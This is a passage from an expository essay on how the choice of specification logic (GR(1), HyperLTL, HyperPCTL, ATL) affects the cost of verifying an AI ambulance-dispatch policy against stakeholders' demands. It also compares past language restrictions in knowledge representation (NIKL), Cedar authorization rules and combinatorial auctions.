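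An equilibrium is also weak assurance for this scheme, because it may leave some parties with nothing. It may be stable only because the other parties would cooperate to punish any party that deviates. An ambulance service and a hospital seem unlikely to cooperate forever to keep a private firm from its goal.

Goals that are either met or missed also provide little information about how well the group does as a whole. To measure this, Gutierrez and colleagues use mean-payoff goals, where every state gives each player a number and the player's payoff is the long-run average. They ask whether some equilibrium satisfies φ and brings the players' total payoff, or the payoff of the worst-off player, up to a given level. Both problems are PSPACE-complete if φ is an LTL formula and NP-complete if φ is in GR(1). Even without a welfare target, E-Nash is NP-complete for a GR(1) specification when the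 players have mean-payoff goals, so writing φ in GR(1) is not enough to keep verification easy if the players' goals take another form.

Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines (2022), in *Pareto-Rational Verification*, start from a fixed policy instead, which is closer to the case of a trained dispatcher. They treat everything outside the system as one agent with several objectives, and consider only the runs that are Pareto-optimal for that agent. A run is Pareto-optimal if no other run the policy allows satisfies all the objectives it satisfies and at least one more. The policy passes if every Pareto-optimal run satisfies the system's own requirement.

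Bruyère and colleagues' results cover parity objectives, which label each state with a number and require the smallest number that recurs infinitely often to be even. A Streett pair fits this form if states in C get 0, other states in E get 1 and the rest get 2. Checking a policy against a parity objective takes polynomial time when every run counts. They prove that the check is co-NP-complete when only Pareto-optimal runs count. If the verifier finds a run that breaks the requirement, it must still check whether some other run would satisfy more of the environment's objectives, in which case the bad run doesn't count.

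The problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of objectives, which Bruyère and colleagues expect to be small in practice. That may be right for a handful of organisations, but the number of objectives is the parameter most likely to grow in a scheme open to everyone with a stake in the system. With LTL objectives, their problem is PSPACE-complete, while the equivalent problem for Nash equilibria is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the definition of rationality can affect complexity as much as the choice of logic.

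### The same restriction under different voting rules

If the parties find that no policy can meet all their demands, they may vote on which to keep. Judgment aggregation, a branch of social choice, studies votes on several connected yes-or-no questions. A formula called the integrity constraint determines which combinations of answers each voter and the group may give.

A simple majority vote on each demand can break the constraint. Suppose the service has enough crews to meet any two of three demands but not all three. One voter chooses demands 1 and 2, another 1 and 3, and the last 2 and 3. Each ballot is feasible, but every demand has a majority, so the group chooses all three. Some voting rules always respect the constraint, but their results are hard to compute. *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (de Haan, 2018) considers six such rules, and computing the result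 is at least NP-hard for all of them when the constraint is unrestricted.

De Haan then considers constraints with a simpler form. A Krom formula is a list of conditions that each join at most two statements with "or", such as "not demand 1, or not demand 2". A condition in a Horn formula can join any number of statements, but at most one of them may appear without a "not". Both forms count as easy because an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether all the conditions can hold together. Krom formulas can describe conflicts between pairs of demands, but the conflict among three demands above can only be written as a Horn condition.

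| Voting rule | Krom constraint | Horn constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Median: choose the allowed result with the fewest disagreements, added up over all ballots | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Slater: choose the allowed result closest to the majority on each question | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Ranked agenda: accept answers in order of support, skipping any that the constraint rules out | polynomial | polynomial |
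| Max-Hamming: keep the largest disagreement with any single voter as small as possible | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The proof for the first two rules under Krom constraints depends on the majority result always being permitted. Suppose it broke a condition with two parts. More than half the voters would have rejected the first part and more than half the second, so at least one voter would have rejected both. That voter's ballot would break the condition, which the rules don't allow. When there are no ties, both rules return the majority result. With conditions of three parts, the three majorities need not have a voter in common, as the example with three demands shows.

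Max-Hamming remains hard to compute even without constraints, because the difficulty comes from the rule itself. It also protects the worst-off voter more than any other rule in the table. A scheme that chose a simple language to make voting easy to compute would still have to give up this rule or accept a computation that may be very slow.

De Haan restricts the constraint that all voters share, not what each voter may ask for, so the results don't apply directly to a limit on parties' submissions. But they have the same structure as the results for GR(1). Synthesising a policy from a single GR(1) demand takes little computation, but this may not hold for many such demands with different assumptions. Thirty of them are easy to check against a finished policy but may be intractable if the parties are players in a game. To promise that a language keeps the computation manageable, a scheme's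 designers would also have to fix the task, the way of combining demands and the maximum number of parties.

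## Which concerns need a richer logic, and what do they cost to check?

Full LTL can express every earlier demand that a fragment excluded, but neither full LTL nor any fragment of it can express the last three demands on the list. The privacy group wants a public log that does not depend on any patient's diagnosis, the equality body wants similar average waits for two groups, and the patient advocate wants callers always to be able to reach a human.

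### Why LTL cannot express them

A policy satisfies an LTL formula exactly when every run it can produce satisfies it. So if a policy satisfies a formula, any policy that can produce only some of the same runs does too. And if two policies satisfy a formula, so does any policy whose runs can each be produced by at least one of them. Each of the three demands breaks one of these rules.

Suppose dispatcher A always lists streets in the public log, and dispatcher B always lists districts. Neither log reveals a diagnosis. Dispatcher C lists streets for the whole run if the first patient has taken an overdose, and districts if not. Every run of C is also a possible run of A or B, so C satisfies any LTL formula that A and B both satisfy, even though C's log reveals whether the first patient took an overdose. Clarkson and Schneider make the general point that under noninterference, which requires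 that secret inputs not affect what outsiders can observe, whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs are possible.

The equality body's demand breaks the other rule. A dispatcher might toss a coin at the start of each run. After heads, people in the north wait 8 minutes on average and people in the south 12, and after tails the waits are reversed. Over all runs, both groups wait 10 minutes on average. A second dispatcher that always favours the north produces only runs the first could produce, but it leaves a gap of four minutes between the groups. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of mean response time, where a slow run may be acceptable if enough other runs are fast.

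LTL can't express the patient advocate's demand either, for the same reason. A system that lets callers ask for a human at any moment has some runs in which the caller never asks. A system with no human staff produces only runs of that kind, so it satisfies every LTL formula that the first system satisfies.

### Comparing two runs

Leaks like dispatcher C's are hard to spot in a single record. In *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021), Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner describe one that Bonakdarpour found on a website for managing conference papers. The site listed two papers as pending, but the presentation session column read "not yet assigned" for one and was blank for the other. The column also read "not yet assigned" for a paper already listed as accepted and was blank for one already listed as rejected, so an author who compared the rows could work out both pending decisions.

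The beginnings of two runs are enough to prove that the dispatcher's log leaks, if the runs have the same calls and traffic but different diagnoses and logs. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement k-safety if the beginnings of at most k runs are always enough to prove a violation. Ordinary safety properties are 1-safety, and the privacy group's demand is 2-safety.

HyperLTL, which Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, can express the demand. It puts quantifiers over runs in front of an LTL formula:

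∀π ∀π′. (other inputs differ) R (logs agree)

For any two runs π and π′, the logs must agree up to and including the first moment when an input other than a diagnosis differs. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) uses formulas of this form to require that one thing depend only on certain others.

The standard way to check such a formula is self-composition. The verifier runs two copies of the system side by side, so each state of the combined system is a pair of states, and a statement about two runs becomes an ordinary statement about one run of the pair. Clarkson and Schneider prove that k copies turn any k-safety requirement into a safety property. For the dispatcher, the verifier starts both copies in an initial state and drops a pair once the other inputs differ. The policy fails if the verifier reaches a pair with different logs before the other inputs differ.

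A million states and a million transitions become up to 10¹² pairs of each. At ten million steps a second, the search takes up to 28 hours instead of a tenth of a second. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Hyperliveness*, write that formulas with only "for all" quantifiers have exactly the same model-checking complexity as LTL. That is true of the complexity classes, because the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial, but the classes don't reflect this increase in running time.

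The actual search may be much shorter, since many pairs can never arise. Symbolic methods also help, because a second copy only doubles the number of variables, from 20 to 40 for a million states. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023) report in *AutoHyper* that one tool based on self-composition handles circuits with thousands of latches (one-bit memory cells).

The strict demand may also forbid too much. If the dispatcher takes heart patients to a cardiac hospital and the log lists destinations, the log depends on the diagnosis and the policy fails. Clarkson and colleagues discuss a similar case, a password checker, which has to reveal whether a password is correct. They compare only runs that agree on the fact the system may reveal. The privacy group could likewise compare only runs with the same destinations. This adds no copies, but neighbours could still guess something from a trip to the cardiac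 hospital.

A more flexible rule would limit how much the log reveals. For a deterministic system whose possible secrets are all equally likely, Clarkson and colleagues limit the leak to n bits by forbidding any set of 2ⁿ + 1 runs that have the same public inputs but all produce different public outputs. Checking a one-bit limit requires three copies of the system, with up to 10¹⁸ combined states, which would take about 3,200 years to search one at a time. Checking a three-bit limit requires nine copies, with up to 10⁵⁴ states.

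A monitor that reads only the real log would be almost useless for this demand, because no two real days differ only in the diagnoses. One solution, which Finkbeiner describes, is to run several copies of a system at once on different secret inputs. A second copy of the dispatcher could receive the same calls with dummy diagnoses, and the monitor could compare the two logs.

### When one run requires another to exist

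Suppose the dispatcher chooses at random between two equally close crews. Two runs with the same calls may then have different logs for reasons unrelated to any diagnosis, and the two-run formula would reject the policy. One solution is to count the random draws as inputs that both runs must share. Another is generalized noninterference, which requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public inputs and outputs of the second:

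∀π ∀π′ ∃π″. G(diagnoses of π″ = diagnoses of π) ∧ G(everything public in π″ = everything public in π′)

Anyone who reads the log then has to consider every possible set of diagnoses. The switch from "for all" to "there is" is a quantifier alternation, and it makes checking much harder.

Finkbeiner's basic algorithm removes the quantifiers one at a time, starting with the innermost. For "there is a third run", it builds an automaton that guesses that run step by step, so the automaton contains a copy of the whole system. To handle the "for all" in front, it has to find the pairs of runs for which no third run exists. This requires the complement, an automaton that accepts exactly what the first one rejects and that can be exponentially larger.

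In LTL checking, the exponential growth is only in the size of the formula, but here it is also in the size of the system. With a million states and a constant of 1, the complement could have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ modes, a number with about 301,000 digits. The verifier can search the complement without storing all of it, so one alternation needs only polynomial memory. Each further alternation requires another complement and adds another exponential.

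Finkbeiner's survey gives the complexity of checking for three shapes of system. The table shows how that complexity grows with the size of the system when the formula stays fixed.

| Quantifiers | Tree | Graph without loops | Any graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| only "for all" or only "there is" | L-complete | NL-complete | NL-complete |
| one alternation | L-complete | NP- or co-NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
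| k alternations | L-complete | complete for level k of the polynomial hierarchy | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete |

L is the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory, and NL is the same with guessing allowed. Both lie inside P. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes that begins with NP and co-NP and lies inside PSPACE. In the last column, the memory may grow as a tower of k − 1 exponentials, so two alternations may need exponential memory.

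A dispatch service that never stops has loops and belongs in the last column. Limiting the length of the run would move it to the middle column, because a model that records the time never returns to an earlier state. Recording the time in one-minute steps over a 12-hour shift turns a million states into at most about 720 million, so a bounded run can save far more here than it did for LTL. A tree of the same size, in the first column, is even easier to check, but a tree needs a separate branch for every history. With just two possible events each minute, a shift has 2⁷²⁰ histories, a number with 217 digits. Trees are more useful for logs of runs that have already happened.

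Requirements that another run must exist can also be broken by narrowing what a program may do. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. It can output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so it meets the requirement that the possible outputs not depend on the secret. If a developer narrows the program so that it always outputs the secret bit, it fails that requirement, even though it does nothing it couldn't do before.

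If a world model includes events that can't really happen, a proof of an LTL formula still holds, because the real runs are among those the verifier checked. But a proof of generalized noninterference may rely on a third run that exists only in the model. The two-run formula doesn't have this problem because it doesn't require another run to exist.

### What AutoHyper measured

The 2014 prototype by Clarkson and colleagues allowed one alternation and checked systems of up to ten states. AutoHyper, published by Beutner and Finkbeiner in 2023, was the first complete tool for any number of alternations. It often avoids building the last complement by testing whether one automaton accepts everything that another accepts, a test for which good programs already existed.

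Beutner and Finkbeiner used it to test formulas with one to four alternations. In theory, each complement should take exponentially longer than the one before. In the tests, total time rose with the number of alternations, but each complement took barely longer than the last, and sometimes less time. The automata seem to have stayed much smaller than the worst case.

All the problems in this test were random. Beutner and Finkbeiner built each system from a set number of states, added each possible transition with a fixed probability, and made sure that the system was connected and that every state had a successor. They chose the quantifiers of each formula and used a generator from Spot, a library for automata, to draw the LTL part at random. They say the result holds "at least on randomly generated test cases". A random formula may relate its runs more loosely than generalized noninterference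 does, which ties the third run to the other two at every step.

Their tests on problems from the literature are more informative about size, though those problems have at most one alternation. AutoHyper proved generalized noninterference for a program with 291 states in 1.5 seconds. For another program with 225 states, the usually fastest method hit the one-minute time limit, while a different method took 45 seconds.

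One test came close to a question of equal treatment. It checked whether Lamport's bakery algorithm, which gives processes turns using numbered tickets, treats them all alike. The algorithm doesn't, because a lower ticket ID gives priority, and AutoHyper took 282 seconds to show this for a version with 996 states. The largest system in that set of tests had 4,941 states and took 96 seconds. The million-state dispatcher is about 200 times larger than that system.

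The comparison also showed that HyperQube, an earlier tool, had given wrong answers on two of 13 problems. A party that needs an unusual logic may therefore have to wait longer and rely on less mature software.

Coenen and colleagues offer a less computationally demanding method that treats the formula as a game. One player builds the "for all" runs step by step, and the other must build the matching run without knowing the first player's later moves. If the second player has a winning strategy, the formula holds. The method can miss true formulas, because the right choice may depend on what happens later, but this was rare in Beutner and Finkbeiner's random tests. The formula held in 61.1 per cent of cases, and the method proved it in 60.4 per cent. Although the method is polynomial in the size of the system, the version Beutner and Finkbeiner tested was slower than AutoHyper.

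All these results are for checking finished policies. Finkbeiner explains that synthesis from HyperLTL is undecidable even for formulas with only "for all" quantifiers, so no algorithm can tell in every case whether a suitable policy exists. Limiting the size of the policy makes the problem decidable. A scheme that builds its policy from the parties' demands therefore has a much better reason to refuse the privacy group than one that only checks a policy.

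### Comparing averages

The equality body needs a logic that can handle probabilities. *HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) extends PCTL, a logic for stating how likely something is from a given state. It adds quantifiers over starting states, so one formula can compare the probabilities from two of them. The system being checked must be a Markov chain, in which every state has fixed probabilities for what comes next. A finished policy produces a Markov chain if the world model supplies every probability.

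Probabilities can matter for privacy too. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour describe a program with two parts that take turns at random. One part sets a public value to 1. The other counts down from a secret number and then sets the value to 2, and whichever writes last decides the result. The result is 1 with probability 1/4 if the secret is 0, but only 1/4,096 if the secret is 5. Both results are possible whatever the secret is, so a requirement about which results are possible would miss the leak.

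A requirement written in HyperPCTL can forbid such differences or merely limit them. For example, it can express differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data may change the probability of any output. A survey on an embarrassing subject can provide differential privacy by having each person toss a coin. After tails, they answer truthfully, and after heads, a second toss decides their answer. Someone whose true answer is "yes" then says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" with probability 1/4, so the truth changes the probability by a factor of at most 3.

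For the equality body, suppose the model has one starting state for a typical call from the north and one for the south. The traffic and the crews' positions then follow at random. The body could require that the chance of an ambulance within 15 minutes differ by at most five percentage points:

∀σ ∀σ′. (north in σ ∧ south in σ′) → |P(ambulance within 15 minutes from σ) − P(ambulance within 15 minutes from σ′)| ≤ 0.05

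But it asked for averages, and HyperPCTL has no operator for them. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour left chains with costs, such as minutes of waiting, for future work. The logic can add probabilities, though, which is enough if the model counts every wait over an hour as 60 minutes. The average wait is then the sum of the probabilities that the caller is still waiting after 0, 1, 2 and so on to 59 minutes, since a wait of three minutes counts at 0, 1 and 2. The formula needs 60 terms for each group.

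The general algorithm makes one copy of the chain for each quantifier. For a fixed formula, its running time is polynomial in the size of the chain, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantifiers. With two quantifiers and a million transitions, 60 passes over 10¹² pairs of transitions would take about 69 days.

The verifier can check this demand on the original chain, without the pairs, because each probability concerns only one caller. Sixty passes over a million transitions take six seconds and give the probabilities for every starting state at once. The verifier then adds them up and compares the two averages.

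Getting the probabilities right is harder than doing the computation. If the world model returns several distributions because nobody knows the correct one, the resulting model is no longer a Markov chain. Finkbeiner lists later logics that cover such models. A simpler, conservative check would compare the longest possible average for one group with the shortest possible average for the other, but it would reject some fair policies.

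If the scheme accepted only safety properties, the equality body could still submit a substitute. The model could count the first 100 calls from each group every month and keep a running total of the difference in their waits. With waits capped at an hour, these counters multiply the number of states by at most 122 million. The difference would then have to stay within the margin whenever both counts reach 100. This requirement is stricter than the original because it applies to every month in every run. A policy that is fair on average would fail if a storm could close the southern roads for a month.

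### Keeping an option open

The patient advocate's demand is much easier to check. The CTL formula AG EF(human) has length 3, so the marking algorithm needs about three million steps for a million transitions, or 0.3 seconds. That is as fast as checking the residents' demand at one address. A scheme that accepts only linear-time formulas would exclude the advocate's demand without saving any checking time.

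Defenders of LTL can reply that the advocate could choose a better requirement. G(caller asks → F(human)) requires that anyone who asks for a human eventually gets one, and adding a deadline would make it a safety property. This formula alone would allow a system that stops offering the option after office hours, since nobody could then ask. But if the model records when the option is available, the advocate can add G(option offered). Together, the two formulas are arguably closer to what patients want.

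The CTL formula is rather weak because it requires only that some possible future leads to a human, and that future might depend on a lucky fault in the telephone system. As with generalized noninterference, a bad policy can also pass because of a route that exists only in the model.

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can require that callers be able to bring about the result themselves. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) replaces the choice between "in every future" and "in some future" with statements about what players in a game can force. ⟨⟨caller⟩⟩F(human) means that the caller has a strategy for eventually reaching a human, whatever everyone else does. The advocate would require this in every reachable state.

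*Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (2023) outlines the standard algorithm, which works backwards like the CTL algorithm but adds only states from which the caller can force the next state to be marked. The algorithm takes polynomial time in the size of the model.

The formula fails if every operator could stay busy forever, so the advocate may need to assume that lines become free. Alur and colleagues show that checking still takes polynomial time under weak fairness, the assumption that anything continuously possible eventually happens. Their method for strong fairness needs polynomial memory and may take exponential time.

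These results assume that callers can see the whole state of the system. Suppose a caller can reach a human only by pressing 7 at one unannounced moment. The caller has a winning strategy according to ATL, but no real caller would find it. A more realistic version of ATL requires callers to act the same way in situations they can't tell apart.

That version is far harder to check. If callers remember nothing, the problem is complete for the class Δ₂ᵖ, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports this result and says the problem is also difficult in practice. If callers can remember everything they have observed, the problem is undecidable. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves this by encoding the workings of an arbitrary computer program in the game.

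How hard a system is to check also depends on how it is described. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) shows that if a compact description replaces a full list of states, the version with forgetful callers becomes complete for P^NEXP, a class of problems whose hard part can take exponential time even with correct guesses.

### The seven demands side by side

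CTL can't express the privacy group's demand, because a CTL formula can no longer refer to one path once a new path quantifier chooses another. HyperCTL*, which Clarkson and colleagues introduced along with HyperLTL, contains LTL, CTL and HyperLTL, so it can express every demand except the equality body's. Checking a HyperCTL* formula takes an enormous amount of computation in the worst case, but a scheme that accepted the logic would not need that much for a simple formula such as the union's.

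The table lists the weakest logic discussed so far that can express each demand. The times are for a model with a million transitions, checked at ten million steps a second. The three fragments are safety properties, bounded horizons and GR(1). The last four demands are the ones that cannot be combined with the other parties' demands in any of these fragments, yet only the privacy group's takes more than a few seconds to check.

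| Demand | Weakest logic | Checking a fixed policy | Fragments that admit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Crew union: no crew goes out after 12 hours on duty | an invariant | 0.1 seconds, if the model records hours | all three |
| 2. Residents: every urgent call eventually gets an ambulance | GR(1) or CTL | 0.3 seconds per address | GR(1); the other two only with a deadline |
| 3. Outlying district: standby crews keep coming if crews keep returning | GR(1) | 0.1 seconds per district | GR(1) |
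| 4. Hospital: the destination plan eventually settles | LTL, or GR(1) if submitted alone | 0.1 seconds | GR(1), but only on its own |
| 5. Privacy group: the log does not depend on diagnoses | HyperLTL with two "for all" quantifiers | up to 28 hours | none |
| 6. Equality body: average waits stay within a margin | HyperPCTL, with capped waits | 6 seconds, if the model supplies every probability | none |
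| 7. Patient advocate: a caller can always still reach a human | CTL | 0.3 seconds | none |

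## What happened when other languages were restricted for speed?

Designers in other fields have also left constructs out of a language so that programs could answer quickly. In the 1980s, this led to a long dispute in knowledge representation, the branch of AI that studies how to store facts and definitions so that a program can draw conclusions from them.

### The case for a small language

A basic task for such a program is classification, which means working out where a new definition belongs among the existing ones. "Person with at least three sons", for example, belongs under "person with at least two children", because everyone who fits the first description must fit the second.

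*A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Levesque and Brachman, 1985) compares two small languages for writing descriptions. In the smaller one, FL⁻, a user can describe a crew that has at least one shift, or a crew whose shifts are all at night, and can join descriptions with "and". The larger one, FL, adds one operator that narrows what a description covers, so a user can also describe a crew whose night shifts are all paid double. An algorithm can compare two FL⁻ descriptions in time proportional to the square of their length. For FL, the same task is co-NP-hard.

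The extra operator allows descriptions that require reasoning by cases. Suppose that at one station every crew with a night shift belongs to the union, and so does every crew whose night shifts are all paid double. Then every crew at the station belongs to the union, because a crew with no night shifts automatically meets the double-pay condition. To work this out, a program has to consider crews with and without night shifts separately. Twenty independent distinctions of this kind give more than a million combinations. An earlier paper, *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (Brachman and Levesque, 1984), called the amount of computation needed "perilously sensitive to small changes in the representation language".

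Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, set out the argument for restriction, as they found it in a 1987 version of Levesque and Brachman's paper, before attacking it. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can depend on a knowledge base only if its answers are sound (everything it infers really follows) and complete (it can infer everything that follows).
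2. A general-purpose system must answer fast enough for the most critical application.
3. Classification should dictate the design of the language, because it is the most expensive operation most systems provide and is as hard as logical inference in general.
4. The language should therefore omit every construct that makes correct classification take more than polynomial time in the worst case.

Levesque and Brachman had considered alternatives to restricting the language. Faster computers help on average but guarantee nothing about the worst case. A program could stop after a fixed time and answer "unknown", but then nobody could say in advance which questions it would answer. Relying on good average speed was no better, because nobody seemed able to say what an average question looked like. In their example, a robot has to find out whether it is raining before it can act, so if the knowledge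 base it asks gets stuck, the robot gets stuck too.

The 1985 paper is more cautious than the four steps suggest. It calls both restricting the language and the alternatives "pseudo-solutions", and concludes that no single language is best. It also accepts that slow worst cases may not matter to a mathematician, who can let a theorem prover run for months and then redirect it. Verifying an AI policy before deployment is usually closer to the mathematician's situation than to the robot's. A developer can wait 28 hours to verify the privacy group's demand, unless the policy changes every day.

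Levesque and Brachman also argued that the power of a richer language determines "not so much what can be said, but what can be left unsaid". A simple database can record that crew 4 is at the station, but it cannot record that either crew 4 or crew 5 is there while leaving open which one. Because nothing in the database is uncertain in this way, a program can answer questions by looking things up and counting.

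### What users could not define

Doyle and Patil based their reply on experience with NIKL, a descendant of the influential KL-ONE system. They listed ten kinds of definition that NIKL and its relatives could not express. The examples below come from six of those kinds.

| Concept | Definition | What the language lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Legally employable person (in the US) | somebody of employable age who is a citizen or a legal immigrant | "or" |
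| Unemployed person | a person who is not employed | "not" |
| Person at risk of infection | somebody in contact with a person who is infected or at risk | definitions that refer to themselves (recursion) |
| Eldest in a group | a member than whom no other member is older | comparisons within an ordered set |
| Progressive tax schedule | a schedule in which the tax rate rises with income | a link between two orderings |
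| Balanced jury | a jury with members from each main social group | sets of representatives |

Doyle and Patil did not prove that these concepts were inexpressible, but for most of them they didn't need to, because the designers had deliberately left out the constructs involved. NIKL is a slightly awkward test of the argument for restriction, because its designers dropped constructs that were poorly defined rather than analysing which ones made classification slow. It still had much the same gaps as languages designed for speed.

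Examples chosen by critics are weak evidence of how often users run into the gaps. Better evidence comes from a project that rewrote ABEL, a program for diagnosing disorders of the body's acid and salt balance, in NIKL. Fewer than a third of ABEL's concepts were classifiable. The language's limits were only part of the reason, since some medical concepts have no exact definition in any language. Doyle and Patil don't say how many concepts were unclassifiable for each reason.

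When users could not define a concept, they could enter it as a primitive, which is a label without a definition. Doyle and Patil call a primitive "fake" if the concept has a definition that the language cannot express. A fake primitive lets people store the concept, but the program can't infer when it applies. If "legally employable person" is only a label, the program cannot conclude that a citizen of employable age is one unless somebody enters that fact. Similarly, a party that got the label "unfair delay" into the dispatcher's world model would depend on whoever decided when the label applied.

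Users could write some constructs that had almost no effect. A NIKL user could declare that "happy" and "unhappy" exclude each other and together cover every emotional state, which looks like a way to express "not". But the classifier did not use these declarations to tell concepts apart, so it merged "unhappy" with "emotional state". This may be worse than a refusal, because the user has no reason to look for another solution.

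Other users built their own mechanisms outside the language. ABEL and XPLAIN, a program that explained treatments with the heart drug digitalis, had originally used the same notion of causation and shared some software, including an English text generator. NIKL could not express much of what they needed, so the people who translated them into it invented different workarounds, which made the two knowledge bases incompatible. Another team, Smoliar and Swartout, found the workarounds so burdensome that they developed a more expressive language. Its classifier had to be either incomplete or very slow in the worst case, which was the problem the restrictions had been meant to avoid.

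A separate restriction caused trouble even for concepts that were easy to define. To keep classification fast and meanings clear, designers stored definitions apart from facts about the world and let the classifier use only the definitions. For example, a treatable disease is a disease for which a treatment exists. But that a particular kidney disease has a treatment counted as a fact about the world, so the classifier could not use it to classify the disease as treatable.

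### Is worst-case time the right measure?

Doyle and Patil's deeper objection was to the standard of speed. "Fast enough for the most critical application" sets no definite limit, since for any guaranteed speed there is some task that needs a faster answer. It also means judging a system by its rarest failures, even though most users can tolerate an occasional late answer and a program can be interrupted if it takes too long. Levesque and Brachman had argued that nobody could characterise an average question. Doyle and Patil replied that operators can estimate average times from experience and update the estimates.

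NIKL's classifier could take exponential time in the worst case, where every concept had a full definition. In practice it was fast because so many concepts were labels without definitions, which left it little to search. The restriction on the language had sped up the system partly by leaving those concepts undefined.

A measure of computing time also leaves out the value of an answer and the use of other resources, such as the hours developers spend forcing their knowledge into an unsuitable language. Doyle and Patil proposed judging a system by expected utility, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. An answer usually loses value gradually with delay, rather than becoming worthless at a fixed moment. A system that answers an important question slowly can therefore be worth more than a fast one that cannot accept the question.

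This is a strong reply to a rule based only on time, but the designer then has the harder job of estimating values and probabilities. Doyle and Patil admitted that they offered no method for computing the best response. Their tolerance of incomplete answers also needs care in formal verification. A verifier that sometimes returns "unknown" can still be useful, but if it sometimes approves a faulty policy, its approval doesn't prove that a policy meets its requirements.

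The restrictions did not guarantee fast answers. Nebel proved in *Computational Complexity of Terminological Reasoning in BACK* (1988) that complete inference was intractable for BACK, one of the restricted systems. The result also applied to KANDOR, another restricted system, which researchers had believed to have a complete and tractable algorithm. Users of these languages had given up "or" and "not" but did not get the worst-case speed guarantee that was supposed to justify the loss.

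### Several languages instead of one

The two sides moved closer together. Doyle and Patil noted in 1991 that some of the improvements they had called for, including the use of full mathematical logic, were already being worked on by Brachman, Levesque and their students. Other researchers studied the descendants of KL-ONE, now called description logics, and worked out how hard reasoning was for many combinations of constructs. In lecture slides, Brachman and Levesque (2005) described the trade-off for these logics as reasonably well understood and named the need for case analysis as a major source of difficulty.

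The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, built OWL 2 on this work in 2009. OWL 2 is a language for ontologies, which are shared sets of definitions for a subject such as anatomy. The full language has "or" and "not", and reasoning in it can take doubly exponential time in the worst case. The standard also defines three restricted versions, called profiles:

- **OWL 2 EL** is for very large sets of definitions, such as medical terminologies.
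- **OWL 2 QL** is for querying large databases.
- **OWL 2 RL** is for systems that reason by applying rules.

The profiles leave out different things, and an author can choose among them or use the full language. EL, for instance, has no "or", but it can still express half of the definition of a legally employable person. An author can write one rule that citizens of employable age are legally employable and another that legal immigrants of employable age are. EL cannot express the converse, that everybody who is legally employable belongs to one of these two groups. A program can therefore confirm that a given citizen of employable age may work. But given only that somebody may work and isn't a citizen, it can't infer that this person is a legal immigrant.

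This settled the dispute in practice by drawing on both positions. The profiles keep Levesque and Brachman's worst-case guarantees, and having several to choose from reflects Doyle and Patil's view that no single restricted language suits every application. The approach works well when each author can choose a profile for a separate project, but it is harder to copy when many parties must write requirements for the same policy.

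### Cedar and the rules for who may do what

Cedar, a more recent restricted language, seems to have been much less painful for its users. Amazon Web Services developed it for writing authorization rules, such as who may read or edit a document. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain that they wanted the language to be expressive, fast, safe and open to automatic analysis, but that expressiveness conflicts with the other three goals.

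Cedar has no general loops and only simple text matching. A rule can search only for membership in a set or in a hierarchy of groups. These limits let a program translate any set of valid Cedar rules into formulas for an automatic solver, and the translation is sound, complete and decidable. The solver can then determine whether a rewritten set of rules allows exactly the same requests as the original.

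Cutler and colleagues illustrate this with a to-do list application. One rule lets all users create lists and see the lists they own, and a second forbids interns to create any. Someone then replaces both with a single rule that makes an exception for interns. The analysis finds that the two versions differ and produces an example of an intern who can no longer see his own lists because the exception is too broad.

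In Cedar, groups can belong to other groups, but no group may contain itself, even indirectly. Stating this condition for every possible group would make the solver's problem undecidable. But a Cedar rule can refer to only a limited number of people and groups, and this restriction lets the translation state the condition only for those.

In tests on rewritten rules from three example applications, translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average. Cedar also decided requests 28.7 to 35.2 times faster than OpenFGA, another authorization system, and 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego, a more expressive language. The comparison with OpenFGA may overstate Cedar's advantage, because OpenFGA's developers had intended the version tested mainly for debugging. Cedar and Rego differ more fundamentally in analysis, because Rego is based on Datalog, a logic language for which no algorithm can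 always decide whether two programs are equivalent.

Cedar's restrictions are most likely to hurt people whose rules depend on complicated searches or text patterns. They would have to put that part of the rule in the application's code, where Cedar's analysis can't check it, much as NIKL's users built mechanisms outside the language. Cutler and colleagues could express all three of their example applications in Cedar, although they simplified one by giving each software repository a single owner. They also translated a sample of Amazon's existing access rules by hand without much difficulty. These tests are good evidence that Cedar covers common rules, but they provide little evidence about unusual ones.

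Cedar's designers had an advantage over NIKL's because they knew what their users would write about. Most authorization rules concern a person, an action and a resource, so the designers could look for constructs that these rules rarely need. NIKL was meant to serve every subject, and a scheme open to anyone affected by an AI system would be closer to NIKL in this respect.

### Which bidders lose when an auction limits bids?

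Auctions provide more direct evidence about who bears the cost of a restriction, because economists can estimate the loss in money. In a combinatorial auction, people can bid on packages of goods instead of single items. This matters if the items are worth more together, but it makes the auctioneer's job harder, because choosing the set of bids that brings in the most revenue is NP-complete (Sandholm, 2002, *Algorithm for optimal winner determination in combinatorial auctions*). One response is to limit which packages people may bid on. *Computationally Manageable Combinational Auctions* (Rothkopf, Pekeč and Harstad, 1998) identifies several structures of permitted packages that keep the computation tractable, and others for which nobody can guarantee this.

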